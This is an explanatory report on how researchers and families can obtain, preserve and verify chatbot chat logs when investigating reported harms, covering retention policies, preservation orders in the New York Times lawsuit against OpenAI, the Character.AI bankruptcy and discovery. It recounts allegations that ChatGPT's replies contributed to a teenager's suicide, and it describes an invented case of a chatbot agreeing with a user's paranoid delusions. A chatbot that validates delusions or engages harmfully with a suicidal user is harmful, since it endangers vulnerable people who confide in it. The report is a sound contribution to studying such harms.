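# Giving independent researchers access to chat logs when investigating harms to users

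## What a chat log can show about a reported harm

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini reply to messages in ordinary language, and people use them for advice and company as well as for work. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a survey in which about half of American adults said they use one. Some users and relatives have reported serious harm from long conversations, including delusions and suicide. The best evidence about such a report is usually the chat log, which is the stored record of the user's conversations and any technical data the company keeps with them. The log is private, and the company that runs the chatbot normally holds it. An independent researcher checking the report has to obtain the log and study it without exposing the people it describes.

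Much of what the public knows about these records comes from one lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI that August. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages in his conversations as self-harm content. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and both sides rely on the same log.

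### What the company stores

A chat log consists mainly of messages, but it also includes a good deal of other data. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, last updated in May 2026, lists the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, everything the user types or uploads, the internet address and time of each request, the device, and the device's general location. Some of these are direct identifiers, which can name or reach a person on their own, such as a name, an email address or an account number. Indirect identifiers single a person out only in combination. For example, thousands of people may share a job, a town or a date, but only one may match all three. Indirect identifiers appear mostly in the conversations, where people describe their lives.

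To judge how a chatbot behaved, an investigator needs data about the chatbot as well as the data about people that a privacy policy covers. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, lists several kinds of data about the chatbot that can accompany a conversation: session identifiers, the version of the AI system, error logs, refusals, violations of the company's rules, and whether the user asked for a reply again.

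The system state includes the model version and the hidden instructions, stored memory, settings and safety checks in force when the chatbot produced a reply. Hidden instructions are text that the company places before the user's first message to steer the model. Any of these can change while the product keeps its name. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to handle distress better, and undesired responses fell by 65 to 80 percent. Someone in distress who sent the same message on 2 October and again on 4 October could have received quite different answers.

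A chatbot's memory, which carries information from one conversation into later ones, is harder to reconstruct than its version number. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as separate from chats, so a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. The newer version of the feature also keeps rewriting a broader summary of the user. ChatGPT can display this summary and sometimes lists the sources that shaped a reply, but OpenAI warns that neither is complete. Someone who opens the memory page in the twelfth week of an episode sees only its current contents. The contents from the third week may survive only on the company's servers, if at all. After a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI keeps a log of it for up to 30 days.

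OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces another input, the safety summary. A specially trained model writes these short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation if a serious danger arises. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations, so some presumably contain mistakes. An investigator who didn't have the note could not tell whether it had influenced an odd reply.

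Companies also run classifiers on conversations to score how likely each message is to belong to a category such as self-harm. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent, and that the number flagged each week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. It also alleges that Raine was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory included his age.

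The lawyers present the scores as a record that OpenAI's systems made at the time. But OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so anyone with the transcripts could have run them through it after Raine's death. A score that OpenAI stored in March 2025 would be evidence of what its systems had detected by then, whereas a later score would show only what the tool was able to detect. The lawyers also say the tool gave a self-harm score of 0 percent to a photograph that Raine uploaded on the day he died, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

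Deleted and temporary chats may be missing from a user's history. A deleted chat leaves the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent erasure within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI makes exceptions for security, legal duties and copies it has already separated from the account. Temporary chats stay out of the history unless the user saves them, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. They can still matter to an incident because they can draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off, as OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains.

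Other companies have different retention rules. Anthropic also erases deleted chats within 30 days, but if its safety systems have flagged a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* A score can therefore remain for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can check whether it was right. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default of 18 months for saved chats and 72 hours for temporary ones. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. These copies are of little use for investigating one person's case because they can't be looked up by account.

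### What the user's own copy contains

A ChatGPT user can request an export, which OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes as a compressed folder holding the chat history and "other relevant account data". The conversations are in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. *ChatGPT Export Format*, a set of notes by an outside developer, also lists uploaded files and feedback records. According to these notes, the export stores each conversation as a graph that branches when the user edits a message or asks for another answer. A screenshot usually captures one branch, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the user rejected four milder replies before getting the one shown.

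OpenAI's description of the export does not mention hidden instructions, safety summaries or classifier scores. An export cannot recover deleted chats, and it covers only the account that requested it. One person can hold several personal accounts, and OpenAI gives instructions for moving conversations between them. A relative who knows of only one account could receive a file that looks complete but omits conversations from the others.

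Screenshots preserve still less, only the words on the screen and perhaps a time or a product name. Even a link made with ChatGPT's sharing feature leaves out the list of memory sources.

### Five questions for checking a report

In an invented case, a woman reports that a chatbot reinforced her brother's belief that strangers were following him. He is now in hospital. The conversations ran for 11 weeks and about 3,000 messages, on two accounts. The chatbot's memory feature was on throughout, and he deleted some of the chats. His sister has 40 screenshots from his phone, which show about 160 of the messages, or a little over 5 percent.

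An investigator who wants to verify her report has five questions to answer, and each calls for different data.

| Question | Needed from the log | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Is the log authentic? | Text, message and account numbers, times | A matching server record, or an unbroken chain of custody |
| Is it complete? | Every account and chat, including deleted and temporary ones | Devices, payment records, people who know of other accounts |
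| What state was the system in? | Version, hidden instructions, memory, settings and safety checks for each reply | The company's dated record of updates |
| How common is such behaviour? | The same fields for a sample of other users | The size of the user population and the method of sampling |
| Did the conversation contribute to the harm? | The order and timing of messages around key events | Medical records, witnesses, other events in the person's life |

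Authenticity comes first because everything else a log can show depends on it. Anyone with a web browser can alter the text of a page before taking a picture of it, and anyone can change a JSON file in a text editor. A chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who has held a file since it left the company's server, guards against this. A researcher can strengthen it by computing a hash of the file at download. The hash is a short code that changes if a single character in the file changes, but it can't detect changes made before the download. The sister has neither a server record nor a chain of custody, and her honesty does not make up for that. The company's copy is also open to doubt because the company has a stake in the result. An export from the family that matches the server record is better evidence than either alone, because two parties with opposed interests would have had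 to make the same change.

Missing messages can change the meaning of the ones that remain. In the Raine case, OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public cannot tell whether the objection is fair. The 2,840 messages missing from the sister's screenshots could include dozens of replies urging her brother to see a doctor, dozens that were worse than anything she found, or a request that the chatbot play a character in a spy story.

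Her screenshots show very little about the system state. Suppose one of them shows the chatbot agreeing that a grey car outside is following him. The model may tend to agree with anybody who writes that way. A memory entry from an earlier week may have recorded the pursuit as a fact. Or he may have written a standing instruction asking the chatbot always to take his side. These explanations point to different faults and different repairs, but the screenshot is consistent with all of them. A researcher who had the model version, memory and instructions could run the exchange again many times and count how often the reply recurs. Even then, part of the cause would remain unclear. JCOTS notes that it is often hard, and sometimes impossible, to know with certainty how a model arrived at a particular output.

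A single log, even a complete one, cannot show how often the chatbot responds this way. It might endorse such fears in one conversation out of a thousand, which would make the brother's case a rare failure, or in half of them, which would make it a general defect of the product. To find out which, a researcher needs to sample other users without regard to whether they came to harm. Companies have published some statistics on distress among their users, but these are much more useful for estimating how many people are at risk than for learning how the chatbot answered a particular kind of message.

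Cause is the hardest of the five to show, as the Raine case illustrates. The family's lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's replies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of risk factors going back several years before he used it. Both counts can be correct, but they don't measure how the chats affected him. OpenAI's evidence about his earlier life comes at least partly from the chats, and a doctor or relative might confirm or contradict it.

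A log shows the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. If the brother described the strangers in his first message, the chatbot did not give him the idea, though it may have made it worse. To judge whether it did, an investigator would need to know such things as what his doctor wrote down the year before, whether he had stopped sleeping or taking medication, and what his colleagues noticed. The investigator can't rely on general research instead, because JCOTS finds little scientific evidence of causal links between chatbot design and emotional harm across whole populations. Nicholas points out that even in ordinary use, a request for help with an email chasing an unpaid debt looks the same whether the writer is a fraudster or someone embarrassed to ask an associate for money.

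### Who has an interest in the log

The company holds the evidence about its own conduct and has an obvious motive to hide damaging material, but some of its reasons for refusing access are respectable. Users confided in the chatbot on certain terms, which the company would breach by sharing their conversations. The company also has trade secrets to protect, and leaked logs could help a competitor. Nicholas gives the example of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who further trained an existing model on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. The training cost $300, and by his account the resulting model reached roughly 90 percent of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

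Users mostly did not expect anyone else to read their chats. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances. Each person also judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their conversations, with the recipient, purpose, consent and other details varied at random. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal information made sharing more acceptable. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. The scenarios were imaginary, and people might feel differently about an inquiry into a death. Still, the results give researchers little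 reason to think that users will accept sharing without consent because the cause is good or the recipient is a university.

The sister's position is also complicated, because her brother did not choose to show her those conversations and may have written about her in them.

Logs also contain information about people who never used the chatbot. OpenAI lets users upload their device's address book, including entries for people who have no account. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about others when, for instance, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact. In the invented case, the brother's messages might include a neighbour's working hours and car registration number, along with the accusation that the neighbour is a spy. The neighbour has not agreed to this and probably doesn't know that the record exists.

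### The access gap

In 2024, Nicholas called the shortage of data the "use case information gap". Companies let outsiders test their products for flaws, which shows what a chatbot can do wrong, but they released almost nothing about what happened when the public used it. He found that, as of August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers, and only ChatGPT, among five leading chatbots, let people download their conversations. On social media, he noted, journalists and researchers could see when videos of children eating laundry detergent capsules began to spread. If a chatbot recommended something equally dangerous, the advice would reach one person at a time, in private. He was mainly concerned with how often harms occur, because lawmakers have to decide which ones deserve attention first.

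By 2026 a few researchers had agreements with AI companies. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, argued that year that these agreements fall well short of what the field needs. It said that they are one-off and limited in time, and that researchers need contacts inside the company even to ask for one. Researchers must then trust that the data are accurate and complete, and may hesitate to publish unflattering results while they depend on the company's goodwill. The organisation is not neutral, since it discloses that it advised the Raine family's lawyers, and its account of what researchers want rests on its own conversations with researchers. But its complaint about trust doesn't depend on its neutrality, because the problem follows from the arrangement itself.

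Its list of what researchers need goes beyond transcripts. They should be able to follow an anonymous user across sessions, since some patterns emerge only over weeks, and to see how memory and other features affected a conversation. They should also be able to connect the transcripts with facts about the person, such as age, health or loneliness. This information would help establish the state of the system and, to some extent, the cause of the harm. The list is designed for studying many anonymous users. An investigator of the brother's case needs the same kinds of data about one man, and has to establish that both accounts were his before anyone removes the details that prove it.

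## Keeping the conversations from being deleted

OpenAI ordinarily erases deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, after which nobody can check them. Chats that stay in a ChatGPT user's history have no such deadline, but the user or anyone else who can unlock the user's phone can delete them at any time.

Recent logs are also easier to search. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers including The New York Times that is suing OpenAI over copyright, say the company keeps logs in searchable "30-day tables" and then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. Investigators therefore have the best chance of finding a complete record within the first month.

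### From a letter to a court order

In the United States, the usual first step is a preservation letter, in which a lawyer tells the company which records to keep and why. The letter is not binding by itself, but judges have ruled that a company must keep evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter in a lawsuit. A clear letter makes it hard for the company to deny that it knew. The duty can begin before anyone sues. Once it begins, the company must suspend its routine deletion and place a litigation hold (or legal hold) on the relevant records.

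The letter should cover more than the messages. In the invented case, the sister's lawyer would list both of her brother's accounts and the dates, and ask for deleted and temporary chats, the memory as it was each week, safety summaries, classifier scores and hidden instructions. If the lawyer asks only for "the chats", the company may keep all the messages but lose the records of the system's state.

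The request to keep the conversations should also come from the family or its lawyer, though researchers can help them decide what to ask for. A company has reason to expect a lawsuit when a patient or relative describes an injury, but little reason to expect one when a researcher asks out of scientific interest.

The two sides in a lawsuit can disagree about what must be preserved. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 and sent a preservation letter on 23 January 2024 covering users' requests and the models' output. OpenAI (2025), in a court filing, says it replied in February that keeping every chat indefinitely would be inappropriate and infeasible, and that the newspaper did not object for ten months. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept deleting chats under its normal policy.

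A judge can settle such a disagreement with a preservation order, which requires a party to keep records it would otherwise delete. The order does not give anyone the right to read them.

### Penalties for losing evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that a judge can impose a penalty when a party that should have kept records in anticipation of a lawsuit failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the brother had exported his chats before the company lost its own copy, the company could argue that his file replaces it.

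How far the judge can go then depends on the party's state of mind. If the loss damages the other side's case, the judge may do only what is needed to repair the damage, such as barring the party from relying on the records that survive. Heavier penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. With that proof, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them. Allman (2020), in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, quotes a description of this "intent to deprive" test as the biggest change made by the 2015 version of the rule. The test is hard to meet when a company deletes records automatically and has promised users that it will.

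A preservation order makes a penalty easier to obtain, because disobeying a court order falls under a separate provision, Rule 37(b). The News Plaintiffs cite New York rulings in which carelessness was enough for a penalty.

Penalties can't restore deleted chats, though. A jury may have to assume that missing conversations were unfavorable to the party that lost them, but a researcher can't treat that assumption as a finding about how the chatbot behaved.

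### The 2025 order against OpenAI

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the publishers' case, directed OpenAI in an *Order* dated 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data" (the chats) that it would otherwise delete, until the court decided differently (Wang, 2025). OpenAI had to keep a chat even if the user had asked it to delete it or a privacy law required deletion.

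Wang had refused a similar request in January 2025, but had asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats of users who wanted them deleted, or make them anonymous. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order, and the publishers suggested in a new letter that the number of deleted chats was significant.

OpenAI's notice to users, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), lists the affected products as the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, and the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt, as were API customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing any of their data. Data that OpenAI had erased before 13 May could not be preserved. But OpenAI says the stored data starts in April, presumably because chats that users deleted in the second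 half of that month had not yet been erased when the order arrived. It moved the data to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can access.

OpenAI immediately asked the court to reconsider. It argued that it already kept tens of billions of chats, which the publishers could sample. In a second *Order*, dated 16 May, Wang (2025) refused because the argument depended on deleted chats resembling the ones people keep. People who had used ChatGPT to get round the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete those chats, and a sample of the remaining chats would then make the practice look rarer than it was.

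A study of harm faces the same difficulty. A user who is ashamed of having asked about suicide may delete those chats first, and a user with delusions of being watched may delete everything. Researchers using the remaining logs would then underestimate how often the chatbot responds badly to such users.

OpenAI took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge who can overrule Wang. In a 3 June filing, it said the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users, who tell ChatGPT about their relationships, finances and business plans. It also said that full compliance would take months of engineering work and that the publishers had no evidence that people delete chats to cover their tracks. According to OpenAI, the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data was irrelevant to their claims, which would leave at most 60 relevant chats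 in every million stored.

That is a serious argument about privacy and cost, but a weaker response to Wang's worry about sampling. Useful chats are so rare that losing the few that people delete could change the result.

On 26 June 2025, Stein refused to lift the order, according to MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A plausible guess about users' behaviour was enough to keep the order in force, even though nobody had yet compared the deleted chats with the others.

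The duty to preserve deleted chats ended by agreement about three months later. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from keeping newly deleted chats as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the duty began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 22 October, OpenAI told users that it would not hand the remaining data to the newspaper, the court or anyone else "at this time".

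The two sides dispute whether OpenAI obeyed. The News Plaintiffs allege that it kept deleting logs, including more than a million chats due to be part of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later had to hand over that sample, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The plaintiffs want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. OpenAI replied in August 2026 that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang had put off deciding an earlier request for penalties.

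The public version of the publishers' motion blacks out much of the testimony about the deletions, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An investigator who receives a log after a preservation order should still ask the company for a written statement of which records it held, from what date, and which it had already lost.

### Everyone's chats or named accounts

The order against OpenAI affected hundreds of millions of people in order to save evidence about a few unknown people. A hold for the brother's case would affect one man with two accounts, as well as the people he wrote about.

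OpenAI has shown that it can manage a narrower hold. Under the October agreement, it searched for accounts associated with about 90 web domains the publishers listed, and it still keeps those accounts' chats, wherever in the world they come from. A lawyer who asks for a hold on two accounts can cite this example if the company objects that the work would be too difficult.

For a single incident, a hold on named accounts preserves almost as many of the relevant conversations as a blanket order would, if the list of accounts is complete. Often it won't be, because a family may not know about a second account. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, according to OpenAI's filing, which leaves no account to name. A narrow hold also does nothing for people whose relatives discover the conversations a year later.

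A blanket order covers all of these people from the day it takes effect. It also preserves chats deleted by users who came to no harm, which a researcher would need to work out how common a failure is.

Keeping a random sample of deleted chats would be a compromise. Saving one in every thousand would reduce the extra storage by 99.9 percent and could still reveal a common fault, though it would almost certainly miss any particular conversation the brother had. In May 2025, Wang invited proposals of this kind, including ways to limit the order or to test whether deleted chats differ from the rest. OpenAI proposed a test, and Wang told the parties to pursue it. The results would be useful to anyone who studies chat logs, but their description in the publishers' motion is blacked out.

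A hold of any scope only keeps the log complete. It does not allow researchers, or even the family, to read the messages. If the brother had deleted a chat in the United States in July 2025, OpenAI might well still have a copy in the locked store, but his sister would need a separate legal means of getting it.

A hold also increases the amount of data that can leak. OpenAI's separate store contains conversations that people tried to delete, so a breach might do more harm than a leak of the same number of ordinary chats. Strict limits on staff access reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. The brother's family might reasonably accept the risk for his two accounts, but the users affected by the blanket order had no say.

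### When the company goes bankrupt

A hold depends on a company that can pay for storage and answer to a court. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters created by other users, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 is a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. By then, Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and its chat logs were potential evidence.

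The logs were also an asset that could be sold. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, writes that the assets on offer included the AI models, the training data and users' private conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice two days after the bankruptcy, warning that any sale had to address safety and privacy. The notice drew on a complaint in which Kentucky said that the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts.

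About 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the only bidder the company had disclosed before the auction was a firm formed a day before its $10 million bid, and the proposed deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Their objection was partly that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

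The company scheduled the auction for 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), it announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The service will keep running and user data will move with it, but the company says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts and data.

This prevents a stranger from buying minors' conversations, but someone still has to store them for the lawsuits. Under the ordinary rules, that is Character Technologies, the company behind the service, because the claimants have sued it or are likely to. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company but does not end its duty to keep the evidence. The buyer would not normally have to keep records it never received.

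The minors' chats would therefore stay with what is left of the old company, which may soon have few staff and little reason to pay for servers. A family that wants the chats kept could ask the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, to name a custodian and set aside money for storage before the sale proceeds are gone.

The chats that matter most to these families are already close to a year old or older, because Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025. In many US states, the time limit for suing over an injury to a child starts only when the child turns 18. A claim over harm to a 13-year-old user might therefore be filed years after the company has stopped existing.

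The sale would also separate the chats from the system that produced them. The buyer would have the models and most of the evidence about the system state, while the old company would have the minors' conversations. An investigator would need the cooperation of both to rerun one of those conversations. A preservation request covering the old model versions and the characters' instructions should therefore go to the buyer as well.

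### After a child's death in the United Kingdom

British law allows a hold to start without a lawsuit. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a coroner investigating a child's death can notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom can then require online services to keep information about the child's use of them. The parents don't have to hire a lawyer or threaten to sue, which matters in the first weeks after a death.

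Whether this applies to a chatbot depends on what else the product does. In 2025, the Online Safety Act mainly covered services where people encounter other users' material, and search services. Character.AI fits the first category because its users publish characters for others to talk to. A chatbot that can search the web, such as ChatGPT, may count as a search service, at least for its search function. An app that offers only private conversations with one built-in companion, with no web search, could fall outside both categories, even though a lonely teenager might confide more in it than in the others.

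The rule would not help the sister in the invented case, since her brother is an adult and alive.

### What the sister could still save

Suppose the brother lives in the United States, used ChatGPT, and went into hospital at the end of week 11. He deleted some chats in week 4 and more in week 10, and had one temporary chat in week 11. His sister's lawyer could write to OpenAI either a week or six months after he went into hospital.

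| Record | Letter after one week | Letter after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chats still in his history | Available to save | Available only if nobody has deleted them |
| Chats deleted in week 4 | Probably gone for at least three weeks | Gone |
| Chats deleted in week 10 | 10 to 16 days left at most | Gone |
| Temporary chat from week 11 | 17 to 23 days left at most | Gone |
| Stored memory | Probably close to its state in week 11 | Possibly rewritten many times, if he has gone on using ChatGPT |

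OpenAI may erase a chat before its 30 days are up, so the days remaining are upper limits. Ten days leaves little time for a letter to reach the right department and for somebody there to find the accounts and stop the deletion. The lawyer should send the letter to OpenAI's legal department with the email address or phone number for each account, and ask for written confirmation that the hold has begun. If OpenAI doesn't answer, the family would have to sue and ask for an urgent court order, which few families could manage within ten days of learning what had happened.

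Other companies' rules would change the result. Gemini keeps temporary chats for up to 72 hours, so this one would have been deleted at least four days before even the earlier letter. On Claude, a chat that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged might be kept for up to two years, so a letter in month 6 could still save it. The family wouldn't know whether the chat had been flagged, so they should ask for flagged chats in any case.

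Even with the earlier letter, the log would have a gap in week 4, when the brother's fears may have been taking shape. The letter should ask how many chats he deleted that week and when. If the company keeps such records, an investigator could at least learn the size of the gap.

Whether the later letter works depends mostly on what the brother does in the meantime. If he comes home in the third month, feels embarrassed and deletes both accounts, OpenAI will ordinarily have erased the conversations by the fourth month. His sister would then have nothing to check her 40 screenshots against.

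## Obtaining logs through a lawsuit

If a company has kept a user's chats but refuses to share them, the strongest way to obtain them in the United States is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Discovery covers records that no export contains, such as classifier scores and hidden instructions, and a judge can penalise a company that withholds them. But only the parties to a lawsuit can use it. In the invented case, the sister probably could not sue over an injury to her adult brother. He would have to sue OpenAI himself, or a court would have to appoint a guardian to sue for him.

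### From a request to a readable file

The brother's lawyer would first send OpenAI a written request describing the records. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the records must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportional, meaning that the value of the evidence has to justify the cost and intrusion of producing it. If OpenAI objects and the lawyers can't agree, the brother can ask a judge to compel production. In many federal courts a magistrate judge rules on these disputes first. The losing side has 14 days to object to the district judge, who can set the ruling aside only if it is "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law".

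A request for the brother's accounts should pass easily, since his 3,000 messages are central to the case and cost little to copy. He would also need other users' chats to show how common the chatbot's behaviour was, but that request would be much harder to justify.

OpenAI would normally hand over its records under a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. Lawyers mark each document with a level of secrecy. At the strictest common level, "attorneys' eyes only", outside lawyers and approved experts can read a document but their client can't. The brother's lawyers might therefore obtain OpenAI's internal safety tests but not be allowed to show them to him.

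Evidence exchanged in discovery goes to the other side, not the court, so the public has no general right to see it. This changes once a party files the evidence to support a motion or uses it at trial. Anyone who wants to keep it secret must then give the judge reasons to seal it. *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in a copyright case against Anthropic, starts its legal analysis from the public's right to know. A judge can also unseal a document later, either in full or with passages blacked out.

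### How a researcher can take part

| Role | How the researcher gets in | What they can read | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert for one side | That side hires them, and the other side may object | Whatever the protective order allows, often including "attorneys' eyes only" documents | Usually only what becomes public in court |
| Neutral expert | The judge appoints them | Whatever the appointment order covers | Whatever the order permits, which may be nothing |
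| Reader of unsealed files | Nobody's permission needed | Documents filed in court, minus redactions | Anything in them |

An expert for one side usually sees the most but can publish very little. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the publishers' expert reached a conclusion about how OpenAI's changes had affected a sample of chats, but the public copy of the News Plaintiffs' motion blacks it out. The expert's client can also decide not to use unwelcome findings. But the opposing side's expert will usually have the same data and a strong motive to find mistakes, which is a tougher check than most published research gets.

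Working conditions can be poor. OpenAI at first let the publishers examine its training data only in one room in San Francisco, on laptops it supplied. The News Plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI's engineers later erased all the programs and search results the plaintiffs had stored on one of the machines.

A US federal judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, though few do. Such an expert could be particularly useful for checking whether a log is authentic and complete. They could compare the family's export with the company's server record, and neither side would have to trust the other's expert.

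Researchers who have no role in a case can read what its parties file publicly and can ask the judge to unseal other documents, as news organisations often do. But they can't use discovery to obtain logs for their own studies. Protective orders generally allow the evidence to be used only in the lawsuit and require everyone to return or destroy it afterwards, so even an expert who has read thousands of chats may have to give them up.

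### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

The publishers' lawsuit is the main example of a request for other users' chats. In May 2024, the publishers asked for chats related to their articles. In a brief filed in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) explains that it compresses old chats so that only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable, and that it would have to decompress billions of chats to find every mention of The New York Times.

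The two sides turned to sampling instead. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats in May 2025 and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted but kept the right to ask for more. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded chats from business and education customers and the API.

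That October, the two sides disagreed over whether the publishers would receive the whole sample. OpenAI offered to search it for agreed terms and for n-grams (short runs of words) that matched the publishers' articles, and to hand over the chats it found. It would use classifiers to describe the rest, for example by estimating how many chats concerned the news. By the publishers' own estimate, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats were likely to involve their work, so almost all of the sample would have stayed private.

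On 7 November, Wang, the magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chat logs. She considered chats without copied text relevant too, because OpenAI claimed fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and that defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused on 2 December to reconsider, because OpenAI had raised no new facts.

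Stein, the district judge, upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists three safeguards for users on which both judges relied:

- the reduction of the request to 20 million chats, from the tens of billions that OpenAI stores
- OpenAI's de-identification of the sample, which means removing or altering identifying details
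- the protective order already in force.

OpenAI had objected to all of these safeguards. In a longer brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that exposing billions of chats would be worse, but that this was "cold comfort" to the people whose chats were among the 20 million. De-identification removes names and account numbers, but a chat about somebody's immigration status or finances is still private, and a reader may be able to work out whose it is. A protective order limits how far the chats can spread, but the lawyers and experts still read them. The users weren't parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had let The New York Times withhold its staff's AI chat logs.

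OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 ruling in which an appeals court overturned an order to hand over thousands of wiretapped conversations because the judge had not first limited it to relevant ones. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein answered that the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. He added that OpenAI had found no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

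The users' privacy interest seems stronger than Stein's comparison suggests. He is right that they chose to send their messages to OpenAI, but few can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. In a letter to the court, however, the publishers called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

OpenAI's alternative also had a weakness, because when one side controls the search tools, the other can't check whether the results are complete, as the National Law Review points out. This would matter even more in an investigation of harm, where a search for "suicide" would miss a user who wrote only about being a burden to everyone.

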